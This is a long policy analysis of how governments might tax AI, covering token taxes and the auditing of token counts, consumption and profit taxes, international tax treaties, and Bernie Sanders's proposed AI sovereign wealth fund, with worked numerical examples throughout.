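### Taxing tokens where people use them

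Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on the AI company's bill. If a customer's tokens cost $1 and the tax is 10%, the company owes 10 cents to the government of the customer's country. Greece or Argentina could therefore tax AI that runs in a data centre elsewhere. This is the main advantage over a compute tax, which an AI company could avoid by running its models in a country with lower taxes.

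The cloud company that runs the model would record token use, calculate the tax and report it to the government. The tax would apply only to AI companies above a revenue threshold, to protect small domestic firms. Governments might wait to introduce it until AI profits were very large.

The proposal covers only final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. Irwin and colleagues take this limit from Korinek and Lockwood. Brookings' *Future tax policy* explains that token taxes work as consumption taxes when final users pay them, so they do not discourage business investment. Lockwood is open to a token tax, according to Bloomberg Government.

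The exemption removes most of the revenue that would make up for lost wages. An insurer that replaces its claims handlers with AI is a business customer, so it would pay nothing, while a student who subscribes to a chatbot would pay the tax. Irwin and colleagues justify the tax partly by governments' loss of labour taxes, but in the stylised job their design would add nothing to the 12. Their judgement that a token tax poses little risk to innovation also depends on this exemption. A government has to choose between a token tax that spares business investment and one that replaces lost wage tax.

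### Checking the token count

AI companies count their own tokens, and customers see only the finished answers. A dishonest company could overstate its token use to customers, who pay by the token, and understate it to the tax office. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies check the counts in three stages, moving to the next stage only if the previous one fails.

In the first stage, the cloud company checks the AI company's reported token counts against its own logs, without seeing how the model works. This is difficult because the same text can be split into tokens in several valid ways, and many models write out long reasoning that users never see. A company could also secretly run a cheaper model than the one it sells. Irwin and colleagues suggest research on watermarks (hidden patterns in the text), on estimating unseen reasoning from questions and answers, and on secure hardware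 that records tokens as the model produces them.

The second stage uses norm-based rates, similar to how Norway taxes oil companies on a standard price instead of the one they report. An independent commission would publish the average number of tokens each type of model uses per request, with separate figures for different languages. Suppose the norm is 1,000 tokens per request, tokens cost $10 per million, and the tax is 10%. A company that handles 100 million requests and reports an average of 600 tokens per request would owe $60,000 on its own figures, but $100,000 at the norm.

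A norm sets a minimum, so some companies could still under-report. A company that uses 3,000 tokens per request could report 1,000 and pay a third of the tax it owes. The averages would also go out of date quickly, because an AI agent working for hours uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering one question.

The third stage would legally require the company to show outside auditors how the model generates its output. This would settle the count, but companies would object to revealing trade secrets, so Irwin and colleagues want it only as a last resort. They concede that every audit would currently need this stage because the problems in the first two are unsolved. In his abstract for an October 2026 INET Oxford seminar, *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration*, Irwin describes many technical, economic and legal questions as unanswered. He plans to model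 the effect of a token tax on the British economy.

Cloud companies are also not always independent of the AI companies they would check. Google runs its own models on its own servers, so it would both check the count and owe the tax. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same duties to a combined company, but that company would still be checking itself.

Much of this auditing may be unnecessary if the tax is a percentage of the bill, because an inspector can compare the AI company's return with the invoices its business customers use to claim deductions. Those customers have no reason to understate what they paid. Token counts matter mainly for free services, flat subscriptions and bundles, where no invoice gives a price for the AI. A government that taxed revenue and used token estimates only for those cases could start sooner than one that waited for reliable audits.

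### The case against taxing AI use

ITIF, Reason Foundation and the Cato Institute all object that taxes on compute and tokens fall on an input to other businesses. The production efficiency argument against taxing inputs applies here, and Michel adds that the tax builds up along the supply chain. Suppose an AI company sells model access for 40 to a software firm, which adds its own work and sells the product for 60. A 3% tax on each sale takes 3 in total, or 5% of the final price. One company that did everything itself would pay 1.8. Companies would therefore have a reason to merge, unless they got credit for tax paid at earlier stages.

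In the interview on TaxProf Blog, Casar replies that a tax on AI grows when AI replaces more people, whereas corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI. Casar also argues that the tax brings in money even if layoffs come before AI companies make a profit. That is an advantage over a profit tax in the early years, but it matters less once employers' profits rise, since in the stylised job the profit tax yields 12 and a 3% levy adds 0.96.

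A second objection is that the tax treats helpful uses of AI the same as uses that replace people. ITIF lists drug development, epidemiology, weather forecasting and fraud detection among the fields where higher costs would slow adoption. Reason Foundation compares a compute tax to cigarette taxes, which are meant to reduce smoking, and argues that computing has too many good uses to be discouraged in this way.

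The tax charges replacement more heavily in many cases because replacement often takes more AI. A 3% levy comes to 0.15 for an accountant who costs 100 and uses 5 of AI, and to 1.2 for the 40 of AI that replaces a whole worker. But a laboratory that spends 40 on AI to design drugs would also pay 1.2, without costing the government any wage tax. In a May article, Casar suggested higher rates for large corporations than for individuals, which would not distinguish the laboratory from the insurer.

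ITIF and the Cato Institute also expect investment to move abroad, and Leddy reports a similar warning from the Tax Foundation about proposals to end tax breaks for data centres. This argument is strong for taxes on chips, chip-hours and electricity, because an operator can avoid them by building in another country. It is much weaker for a levy on what domestic customers pay, because they owe it wherever the servers are. A heavy levy could still hurt domestic firms that compete with foreign ones. A 3% levy raises an exporter's AI costs from 40 to 41.2, but a 56% levy raises them to 62.5, while foreign rivals still pay 40.

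Casar answers the objection about competition with China by rejecting the race, which he expects both Chinese and American workers to lose. His view that slower adoption is "a feature as much as a bug" is a value judgement, and it does not help exporters that lose customers.

A country that taxes American AI companies may also face retaliation from Washington. Irwin and colleagues cite US threats to impose tariffs on countries with digital services taxes. They recommend that groups of countries introduce the tax together, as the EU did with its data protection rules.

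Michel's objection that the tax base is too small is more damaging. He cites a forecast of $1.4 trillion in AI spending next year and notes that even a 100% tax on it would not cover the federal deficit. That standard is too demanding, because a government only needs to replace the wage tax it loses, and $330 billion is about 24% of the forecast spending. But a token tax would miss much of the $1.4 trillion, which probably includes data centre construction. A 3% tax on the whole amount would raise $42 billion.

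ITIF doubts that the problem exists. It argues that the labour share has fallen mainly because more income goes to housing and self-employment, while the share going to machines and software has not grown. This evidence about past income is useful. ITIF also estimates that at most 8% of jobs are at high risk of automation, but that estimate dates from 2017, before modern language models.

Reason Foundation considers it too early to rewrite the tax system. The computer scientist Serena Booth, quoted by Rep. Greg Casar's office, answers that a tax on AI raises little revenue if AI replaces few jobs. But people could use a great deal of AI without losing their jobs, and the tax would still collect from them. A low rate of 2% or 3% would limit the harm if warnings of job losses proved wrong, but it would also raise little if they proved right.

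### Models that companies run themselves

Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. A company that runs one this way doesn't pay for tokens and may not use a cloud provider, so there may be no sale to tax and no seller to collect and report the tax.

Suppose the AI service in the stylised job costs 40, while running an open-weight model in-house costs 45, including servers and staff. With a 10% levy the service costs 44, and the employer keeps buying it. With a 15% levy it costs 46, so the employer switches. The government then collects no levy and only 11 in profit tax, compared with 12 if there were no levy, because the employer's costs are higher.

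The break-even rate here is 12.5%. Small firms without technical staff would face higher in-house costs and would switch only at a higher tax rate, while large employers could spread the costs over thousands of jobs. The low rates that Amodei and Casar suggest are probably too low to cause this kind of avoidance. A rate of 56% would drive away large employers, whose payments for AI would be the largest part of the tax base.

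Under Casar's bill, a company that deploys an open-weight model pays the tax if it uses the model to cut workforce costs. This condition has the same problem as layoff levies, because the government would have to establish why staff numbers fell. It would also have to estimate the market value of tokens that nobody sold.

Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, with secure hardware that shows how much their owners use them. A register would help find large private data centres but would miss smaller models that run on ordinary office computers. A country would also need cooperation from chipmakers and other governments.

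Irwin and colleagues also suggest combining a token tax with a tax on operations. The operations tax would reach companies that run their own models on domestic servers, but companies that buy a service running on domestic servers would pay twice unless they received a credit. A company could still put its servers abroad and connect to them from home. To tax that use, the tax office would have to treat the company as buying AI from its own foreign branch, as tax law already does for other services between related companies.

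## Taxing profits and consumption across borders

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers pays no AI supplier, so a levy on AI use can easily miss it. But the company still reports profits, and people still buy what it sells. Taxes on profits and consumption therefore reach the gains from replacing labour without governments having to measure AI use, and most countries already collect them. Their main weakness is that the profits, and the people who spend them, may be in another country.

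### From taxing wages to taxing spending

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) make the fullest case for relying on consumption taxes in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the technical paper behind their Brookings article. They assume that AI eventually does almost all paid work, and they divide the change into two stages. In the first stage, people earn less and less from work but still consume most of the economy's output. In the second, a growing share of output also goes to AI systems.

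As wages shrink, even a very high tax on them raises little. In the paper's model, the most that a government can collect from wages, as a share of GDP, is

L / (1 + εL)

Here L is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people cut their working hours when a tax reduces their pay. The formula holds the amount of capital constant. With an illustrative ε of 0.5, it gives these results:

| Labour share | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of GDP |
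|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% |

US federal, state and local governments together collect about 25% of GDP in tax. If the labour share fell to 30%, even an 87% tax on wages would barely raise that much. Revenue might still rise in absolute terms if AI made the economy much larger.

Consumption taxes keep raising revenue for longer because people spend money from every source. A 20% income tax and a 25% tax on purchases each collect $20,000 from someone who earns $100,000 and spends all of it. But the purchase tax also collects $200,000 from someone who spends $1 million of savings, which the income tax would miss. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax amounts to a wage tax plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. An unexpected increase would therefore fall on pensioners who have already paid income tax on their savings.

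They prefer this to taxing the normal return on capital, because a tax on the return takes more the longer people wait to spend. If savings earn 5% a year, a 30% tax on the return takes 13% of what a saver could have bought after ten years and 35% after thirty. A consumption tax takes the same share whenever people spend. Korinek and Lockwood prove that replacing a tax on the normal return with a higher consumption tax can leave everyone better off. The proof requires that people can borrow freely and that nobody's earning power changes over time. Displaced workers meet neither condition, so the result applies less well to the transition than to the economy that follows it.

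By their estimate, replacing all US taxes with one on consumption would take a rate of about 37.5%. Standard VAT rates in the European Union run from 17% to 27%, but those countries also collect income and payroll taxes. Replacing only lost wage tax would take a much lower rate. If AI permanently replaced one American worker in ten, $330 billion a year would be at risk. US consumption is about two-thirds of GDP, or $19 trillion, so a 1.7% tax on all of it would raise that amount. If exemptions removed half of the base, the rate would have to be 3.4%. Either rate would need to be somewhat higher if displaced workers spent less.

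If wages disappeared altogether, the argument for taxing consumption would extend to extreme rates. People would differ mainly in how much capital they owned, and a consumption tax that funded equal payments to everyone could even out their spending without discouraging work. Suppose one person can afford to consume 900 a year and another 100. With a 100% tax and equal payments, they would consume 700 and 300. With a 900% tax, they would consume 540 and 460.

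No government could collect a tax of 900%, because people would buy on the black market or do more for themselves. Korinek and Lockwood therefore allow a supporting tax on capital income once consumption taxes reach their practical limit. They also expect that charging different rates on different goods will become worthwhile. A uniform tax makes dishwashers more expensive but does not tax time spent washing up, so it encourages people to wash up by hand. The waste from such distortions grows roughly with the square of the tax rate, which makes it minor at 10% and serious at 50%. Governments could tax digital services, which they can monitor easily, more heavily than goods that people often sell for cash.

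An ordinary VAT can cover AI services bought by final consumers, such as chatbots or robotic home cleaning. AI that firms use in production should stay untaxed, for the reasons Diamond and Mirrlees gave. Korinek and Lockwood mention one exception, from Korinek's work with the economist Joseph Stiglitz. A tax on technology that replaces workers can steer inventors towards tools that make workers more productive, but the tax stops working once labour has lost most of its value.

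Consumer AI is a small tax base. If 100 million people paid $20 a month for a chatbot, a 20% tax would raise $4.8 billion a year. Most of this plan's revenue would come from food, housing, cars and everything else people buy.

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, agrees that consumption taxes will probably grow but does not consider this radical. Most rich countries have a VAT, and US income tax already exempts many kinds of saving, so for most households it works much like a consumption tax. If AI brings abundance, the necessary rates would be low and uneven rates would not be worth the complexity. Weinzierl thinks supporting displaced workers is the harder problem, and would rather subsidise work than pay everyone a basic income.

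### Whether people without wages can pay

Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* reports accounting professor Bret Bogenschneider's argument that if AI replaces people, governments lose sales tax, VAT and property tax as well as income tax, because AI does not buy goods and services. He is wrong about property tax, since companies also pay it, as data centres do in Loudoun County, but his point about VAT is stronger.

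In the stylised job used to compare importing and hosting, the worker costs 100 and takes home 70. If the worker spends it all and VAT is 20%, the government collects 11.7 in VAT on top of the 30 in tax on the wage. AI that costs 40 then replaces the worker. The employer saves 60, pays 12 in profit tax and passes 48 to shareholders. If the shareholders live in the country and spend a third of this, the government collects 2.7 in VAT, but if they live abroad, it collects none. The government could pay the worker a benefit of 30 and collect 5 in VAT when the worker spends it, but this would only recover part of the benefit.

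Korinek and Lockwood answer that shareholders will pay consumption tax when they eventually spend what they save. That is little help to a ministry that has to pay unemployment benefits this year, and no help if the shareholders live in another country, because they will pay the tax there. A consumption tax can therefore replace wage tax in a country whose residents own the AI companies, but a country that imports AI has to tax the money before it leaves.

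For people who own large amounts of capital at home, Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing income minus net saving at rising rates. Someone who earned $10 million and saved $8 million would pay tax on $2 million, at a higher rate than someone who spent $30,000. This addresses the complaint that consumption taxes fall hardest on the poor, but it doesn't bring in revenue any sooner.

### When AI systems absorb the output

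Consumption taxes would also fail if hardly anyone consumed the output. Korinek and Lockwood describe three ways this could happen. A few owners might be so rich that they reinvest nearly everything. AI systems might accumulate resources for their own purposes. Or a government or non-profit might run the AI for the public's benefit and have to decide how much to pay out.

In one model, an AI system owns all the capital. Each year it uses some of the output for its own goals, which the government cannot tax. The government taxes the remainder, and the AI system reinvests what is left. People live entirely on the tax revenue. A higher tax now leaves less to reinvest, much as cutting more timber now leaves less forest to grow.

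In the simplest version, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4%. The tax applies to the AI's whole stock of capital, not only to the year's income. If a stock of 100 grows to 120 in a year, after the AI's own consumption, the tax applies to all 120.

| Tax rate | First harvest | Capital left | Harvest ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
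| 4% | 4.8 | 115.2 | 19.8 |
| 20% | 24 | 96 | 16 |

Patient people should choose the lower rate. The best rate is 4% however fast the AI grows, but only because of the particular way the model values consumption. If people are less willing to wait for a richer future, fast growth is a reason to take more now, and with the growth in this example the best rate rises to about 11%.

Corporate income tax could provide the legal basis for a harvest tax, since it already applies to entities that are not people. But companies can deduct depreciation and interest, which roughly exempts the normal return. The harvest tax would have to reach that return, so legislators would need to remove those deductions. Taxes on computing hardware and robots, which Korinek and Lockwood oppose for now, would also become useful.

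Weinzierl argues that if people still control AI, taxing capital would be easier than Korinek and Lockwood fear. Governments already tax dividends, capital gains and company profits, and discouraging some investment matters little when everything is abundant. Taxing the owners would also help the public accept the system as legitimate. If people have lost control, he asks why the AI would allow anyone to tax it.

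That last objection is hard to answer, and it makes the model a poor guide to a world of truly autonomous AI. The case of rich owners who reinvest nearly everything does not depend on AI being truly autonomous. A finance ministry could face a mild form of this problem much sooner, because a company that keeps reinvesting can postpone its profit tax for years.

### Taxing rent without taxing the normal return

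A cash-flow tax is the textbook way to collect economic rent without taxing the normal return. Firms deduct the full cost of an investment immediately but cannot deduct interest. If the tax rate is 40%, the government in effect pays 40% of the cost and takes 40% of the proceeds.

Suppose a company invests $100 million in an AI project that pays out once, a year later, and its investors require 8%. These are the results in today's money:

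| The project brings in | Gain before tax | Tax | Gain after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 million | −$16.7 million | −$6.7 million | −$10 million |
| $108 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $150 million | $38.9 million | $15.6 million | $23.3 million |

The tax does not make a profitable project unprofitable, whatever the rate. Korinek and Lockwood note that governments could in principle tax identifiable rents at close to 100%.

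Allowing a deduction for interest as well would undo this, as it does for debt-financed machines under current US law. After its $40 million tax saving, the company borrows only $60 million and pays $4.8 million in interest. If the project brings in $105 million, it loses money before tax. With the interest deduction, the company ends up $120,000 ahead, so a wasteful project becomes profitable at taxpayers' expense. Bogenschneider's proposal to phase out interest deductions on borrowing for AI and robots would remove this subsidy.

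Losses are the harder part of the design. A company with no other income can use its $100 million deduction immediately only if the government pays it $40 million in cash, which few legislatures would accept for an AI start-up. The government could instead let the company carry the loss forward with interest. At 8% interest, the company could deduct all of the $108 million it earned a year later and owe nothing. Without interest, it could deduct only $100 million and would owe $3.2 million, a tax on the normal return.

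High profits can also be a reward for risk, even if they look like rent afterwards. Suppose ten companies each invest $100 million, nine lose everything and one returns $1.08 billion. Their average return is 8%, which is what investors require. A 40% windfall tax on the winner's profit above 8% would take $389 million and cut the average payout from $108 million to $69 million. Nobody who expected the tax would invest. A windfall tax is therefore safest where profits come from something nobody has to risk money to create, such as spectrum or scarce land, or where the state has shared in the losses.

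Windfall profits taxes also need the right threshold. Windfall Trust proposes a progressive corporate tax under which a company with $100 billion in profit might pay over 30% and a small business 20%. But $100 billion earned on $1.5 trillion of capital is a return of under 7%, while $1 billion earned on $2 billion is a return of 50%. Basing rates on the return on capital instead of company size would target rent more accurately. It would also give large firms less reason to split up, which Windfall Trust concedes is a weakness of its proposal.

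### Why leading AI developers pay little profit tax

The losses that currently spare OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI federal income tax will keep reducing their tax bills after they become profitable. US law lets a company carry losses forward indefinitely and use them to offset up to 80% of its taxable profit in a later year. A developer that had lost $40 billion and then earned $20 billion a year would owe $840 million, or 4.2% of its profit, in each of the first two profitable years.

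Large technology companies are profitable, but they are also buying huge numbers of servers. Bogenschneider explains that a company that keeps reinvesting has little taxable income, because deductions for new investment offset its profits. Deducting the full cost of servers immediately only postpones the tax, and the delay lasts as long as investment keeps growing. If the servers earn economic rent, the government collects its share later.

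A pure cash-flow tax would make the early years worse for the budget. A developer that spent $30 billion more than it took in would be owed a refund of $6.3 billion at the 21% rate. Taxing rent is therefore a sensible way to share in AI profits in the 2030s but a poor way to fund transition support in 2027. A ministry that needs money earlier has to tax consumption, revenue or the profits of companies that use AI.

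### What an importing country can legally tax

Little of the profit on imported AI is taxable where customers use it. Windfall Trust reports that Google pays over 80% of its corporate tax in the United States, where it earns less than half of its revenue. Human Rights Watch cites an analysis finding that six large American technology companies earned nearly half of their $11 trillion in revenue abroad between 2015 and 2024, but booked only 30% of their estimated taxes to foreign governments. Facebook has about 65 million users in Bangladesh but no office there.

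Many countries, including all EU members, require foreign sellers of digital services to charge value-added tax (VAT) at the customer's local rate. A student in Spain pays Spanish VAT on a subscription to an American chatbot. A business customer normally records the VAT itself and deducts the same amount, so a factory or shop that replaces a worker with AI pays no net VAT on the AI. The government still collects VAT on the finished product, and the amount stays the same as long as customers spend as much as before.

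Banks, insurers, hospitals and schools are an important exception. In the EU they mostly charge no VAT on their own services, so they cannot reclaim the VAT they pay on purchases. An insurer that replaces a claims handler costing 100 with AI costing 40 pays another 8 in VAT at 20%. Its saving falls from 60 to 52 and its profit tax from 12 to 10.4, so the government collects 18.4 in total instead of 12. EU countries already have a substantial, unintended tax on replacing workers in finance, which economists who want production to stay untaxed would regard as a flaw.

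**Digital services taxes** take a percentage of a large company's revenue from local users, even if it has no office in the country. Korinek and Lockwood support them as consumption taxes on services that people buy, but existing versions usually fall on advertising and online marketplaces, where the paying customers are often businesses. A government would have to extend the definition of taxable services to cover AI subscriptions and agents.

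A tax on revenue is also an imprecise way to tax profit. A 3% charge takes 30% of the profit of a company with a 10% margin and 7.5% of the profit of one with a 40% margin, and a loss-making AI developer pays it too. Small economies have raised little this way. Kenya's 1.5% tax on foreign platforms raised $5 million in 2024, which implies that it covered only about $330 million of sales. Kenya replaced it in December 2024 with an effective 3% levy on foreign providers' gross digital revenue, and the two taxes together raised $12 million in a fiscal year.

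Under a withholding tax, the local customer deducts a percentage of its payment to the foreign supplier and sends it to the tax office. With a 10% rate and a fee of 40, the government receives 4. Suppliers often insist on receiving the full fee, so the employer pays 44.4 and total tax revenue rises by about 3.6. Withholding works well for business customers, who file tax returns anyway, but badly for individuals paying by card.

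Tax treaties are the main obstacle. Treaties based on the OECD model generally stop the customer's country from taxing royalties. They also treat ordinary service fees as business profits, which that country can tax only if the supplier has a permanent establishment there. The UN model treaty has offered a clause on automated digital services since 2021, but it applies only between countries that have both adopted it. Kenya has no tax treaty with the United States, so it has more freedom than most countries. Human Rights Watch says countries that opt out of such treaties typically gain little because they struggle to enforce the tax alone.

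**Corporate tax on the supplier.** If the supplier has a taxable presence in the country, the country can tax the profit attributed to that presence, but this profit is often very small, as with data centres. A local sales office that reports a 3% margin on the fee of 40 earns 1.2 and pays 0.24 in tax at a 20% rate.

### The international rules in late 2026

The OECD, working with over 140 countries, tried to fix this with two agreements. One, Pillar One, would let customers' countries tax a quarter of the largest companies' profit above a 10% margin. Suppose an AI supplier has $100 billion in revenue and $40 billion in profit, and makes 5% of its sales in one country. Its profit above the 10% margin is $30 billion, and a quarter of that is $7.5 billion. The country could tax 5% of this, or $375 million, and would collect $94 million at a 25% rate. A 3% digital services tax on the same sales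 would collect $150 million, even if the supplier made a loss.

Pillar One has stalled, mainly over US objections. The other agreement, Pillar Two, sets a 15% minimum tax on groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. If a group reports $1 billion of profit in a country that taxes it at 5%, other countries where the group operates can collect the missing $100 million. According to Windfall Trust, Pillar Two is going ahead with an exemption for American groups. A country can still charge its own 15% minimum on profit that an American group reports there, but cannot collect the shortfall on profit the group reports elsewhere. For countries that buy most of their AI from American companies, the exemption removes much of the benefit.

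Windfall Trust would build on these agreements by raising Pillar One's share from 25% to as much as 50% and the minimum tax from 15% to perhaps 25%. It roughly estimates that a 25% minimum would raise at least $400 billion a year worldwide. The estimate assumes that American groups take part, which is why Windfall Trust presents the plan as long-term.

Developing countries have put more hope in a UN tax convention, which would give them a larger role in setting the rules. African governments want the right to tax companies where payments and customers are. Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026) reports that the August round in New York moved to line-by-line drafting but did not resolve the dispute over taxing rights. A revised draft followed on 16 November, and the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*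 notes that several of the most important questions are still open. The current session in Nairobi runs until 10 December, and governments could adopt the convention in 2027. The United States has walked out of the negotiations and would not be bound by the convention, so it could help members tax American companies only where no treaty with Washington prevents it.

The EU is considering a digital tax of its own to help fund its 2028–2034 budget. António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, has proposed a 3% charge on large companies' revenue from advertising, online marketplaces and user data, according to EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* (2026). The charge would not cover an employer's payments for an AI agent, though it might cover revenue from a chatbot that carried advertisements. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which opposes the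 levy, estimates that it would raise about €35 billion over seven years, roughly 2% of the planned budget.

Every member state would have to agree to an EU digital tax. Spain, Denmark, Italy and France support digital taxes and Germany is open to the idea, but Sweden, Malta, the Netherlands and Ireland are reluctant (Kitson, *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*, 2026). Commission President Ursula von der Leyen claimed "broad support" after the November summit (The Brussels Times, *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts*, 2026). Days later, Ireland's EU affairs minister, Thomas Byrne, warned that damaging companies' ability to compete and hire would be "self-defeating" (Euronews, *EU budget talks*, 2026). Ireland has an interest in the outcome because much of its corporate tax comes from foreign multinationals.

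US threats are a larger deterrent. In June 2026 President Trump promised an immediate 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies, overriding existing trade deals (Xinhua, *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax*, 2026). The tariff may be hard to impose immediately, because the Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's earlier tariffs in February and the law he used to replace them allows tariffs for only 150 days. Section 301 of the Trade Act is a slower route because it requires an investigation first. The US Trade Representative used it in November to find against 14 economies over manufacturing overcapacity (USTR, 2026), so it is clearly usable.

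More than a dozen countries have digital services taxes despite such threats, but US pressure has led others to withdraw theirs. A ministry can estimate how much risk is worth taking. Suppose a country sells $50 billion of goods a year to the United States, and a digital tax would raise $500 million a year. Suppose also that a 100% tariff would halve those exports, and that exporters would find other buyers for half of the lost sales. If the government loses 30 cents in tax on each dollar of sales still lost, the tariff would cost it $3.75 billion a year. The digital tax is then worth having only if the chance of the tariff is below about 13%.

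### Comparing the options

If the worker finds no other job, an importing country collects 12 in profit tax from the stylised job, compared with 30 in tax on the old wage. The table shows what each option would add to the 12.

| Option | Added to the 12 | Ease of collection | Risk of US retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the country's own profit tax from 20% to 25% | 3 | Easy, since employers already file returns | Low |
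| 20% VAT, employer can reclaim it | 0 | Easy | Low |
| 20% VAT, employer is a bank or insurer | 6.4 | Easy | Low |
| 3% digital services tax that covers AI | 1 to 1.2 | Moderate, since the accounts are abroad | High |
| 10% withholding tax | 3.6 to 4 | Easy from businesses, but treaties often forbid it | Medium |
| Profit tax on the supplier's local sales office | 0.2 | Hard, because the margin is open to dispute | Low |

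The digital services tax carries the most risk and adds little. An importing country would do better to start with taxes on its own companies and consumers, which apply equally to domestic and foreign suppliers. VAT still carries some risk, because Trump has compared it to a tariff, but a tax that local sellers also pay is hard to call discriminatory.

A 25% profit tax and 20% VAT would together raise 21 from the insurer's replaced job, more than two-thirds of the old wage tax. They would raise only 15 from a factory, because it reclaims its VAT. The higher profit tax would also fall on every other company, so a ministry should keep it on economic rent by letting companies deduct investment immediately and ending the deduction for interest. A slightly higher VAT on everything people buy could cover much of the remaining gap, as long as enough income stays in the country for people to spend.

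Withholding taxes deserve more attention, especially in countries without a tax treaty with the US. Countries that have one could ask for a clause on AI fees when they next renegotiate it. Governments that still want a digital services tax have reason to draft it now, include AI fees in its definition, and delay its start until a group of countries adopts it together. A small country that acted alone would risk its exports for a sum like Kenya's $12 million.

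## Taking a public stake through a sovereign wealth fund

A profit tax raises nothing from an AI developer that makes losses, however highly investors value it. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in June 2026, according to Newsday, yet it pays no federal corporate income tax. If the government owned 5% of the company, its shares would be worth about $48 billion. Anthropic would have to earn about $230 billion in taxable profit before the 21% corporate tax raised that much.

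The main reason for a state to hold shares in AI companies, usually through a sovereign wealth fund, is that share prices rise as soon as investors expect profits, which can be years before the companies make any.

### How a stake compares with a profit tax

Suppose a company earns $100 million a year, pays all of it to shareholders and never needs new money. Investors who require an 8% return would value it at $1.25 billion. A 20% tax on its profit would bring the government $20 million a year and reduce the value of the owners' shares to $1 billion. If the company instead gave the government a fifth of its shares as non-voting shares, the government would receive the same $20 million a year and the other owners' shares would again be worth $1 billion.

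A stake comes on top of existing taxes. If a company pays 21% tax on $100 million of profit, a 20% stake gives the government a fifth of the remaining $79 million, for a total of $36.8 million.

In practice, companies keep much of their profit, so a public stake and a profit tax give different results. A developer that spends everything it earns on servers may owe little tax for years while its share price keeps rising. The government can turn that rise into cash only by selling shares or borrowing against them. If it sells early, it receives a price based on what investors expect the company to earn and gives up its share of the profits the company actually makes.

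Share prices also swing more than tax receipts. The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, while federal corporate tax receipts fell by about 36% between 2000 and 2003.

A one-time stake can discourage new investment less than a profit tax does. People who buy new shares afterwards pay a price that already reflects the government's holding, so it costs them nothing. For this to hold, they have to believe that the government will not take more later.

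A country that hosts the AI company could fill much of the gap in wage tax by taking a stake in it. In the worked example, the old wage raised 30 in tax, while taxes on the profits of the employer and an American supplier raise 18. The supplier earns 24 after tax, so a 50% stake would add 12 and close the gap, while a 5% stake would add 1.2. Both figures assume that the supplier pays out all its profit.

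Bearer-Friend argues in GW Today's *How Could Tax Policy Mitigate Harms Caused by Artificial Intelligence?* that a public fund would protect people who lose wages, because it would be worth a lot if AI's economic impact is large. That is true if a few suppliers keep high margins, but if competition pushes the price of AI down to its cost, workers can lose their jobs while AI companies' shares are worth little.

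### How the Sanders bill works

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would work as follows:

1. The tax applies to any company whose AI business takes in more than $200 million a year. AI business includes large AI data centres, the chips and equipment inside them, advanced robotics, and models whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations.
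2. A company that also does other business has to separate the two within 90 days.
3. The AI company issues new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury owns half of it. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100.
4. Whenever the company later issues shares to investors or staff, it gives the Treasury the same number.
5. The shares go into a fund, which pays out 5% of its average value each year for direct payments to Americans and for services such as health care, education and housing.

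A company with $199 million in AI sales would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would give up half its shares. The definitions also extend well beyond companies like OpenAI, so a maker of warehouse robots or self-driving tractors could owe the tax.

The 90-day deadline for separation looks unworkable. Google runs its search engine and its AI models on shared infrastructure, and AI writes some of the answers in its search results. The US government's breakup of the telephone company AT&T took effect in January 1984, two years after the settlement. Read literally, the bill would also bar companies with other businesses from holding shares in an AI company, so Microsoft would have to give up its stake in OpenAI.

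A commission of seven would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would nominate four members from lists written by the Senate majority leader and three from lists written by the Speaker of the House. No more than four members could belong to the same party, but the minority party's leaders would have no list of their own. Members would serve five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

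The commission would also choose directors for each company's board. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but it would not be required to earn a good return. The directors could pursue these goals even against the company's financial interests, and shareholders could not sue them for it. A commission that used its votes to prevent layoffs would reduce the profits that are supposed to pay for the fund's distributions.

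Opponents would probably argue in court that the bill seizes property. If they won, the government would owe shareholders the market value of their loss, and the fund would gain nothing. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, reply that a tax does not have to be in cash, and cite a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. In June 2026, Roll Call wrote in *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* that the bill had little chance of becoming law while Republicans controlled Congress.

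### Checking the $1,000 payment

Bernie Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, since the 5% payout would be $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of the roughly 343 million people in the United States. That total is slightly more than the $330 billion a year at risk if AI permanently replaced one American worker in ten.

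The fund would struggle to find the cash, though. Under the bill, no payout may require the fund to sell shares. Unless the fund borrowed, the companies would have to pay dividends worth 5% of their value. That would cost them $700 billion a year, because private shareholders would receive the same dividend on their half.

| Yearly dividend as a share of company value | Cash for the fund | Payment per person |
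|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, typical of the largest technology companies | $35 billion | $102 |
| 1.2%, about the average for large US companies | $84 billion | $245 |
| 5%, the bill's target | $350 billion | $1,020 |

The commission could vote for higher dividends, but companies would then have less to spend on research and servers, and unprofitable ones would have to borrow or issue shares to pay the dividends. When reporters asked Sanders what would happen if AI companies kept making no profit, he answered, "We will see what happens" (Munis, 2026, *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*).

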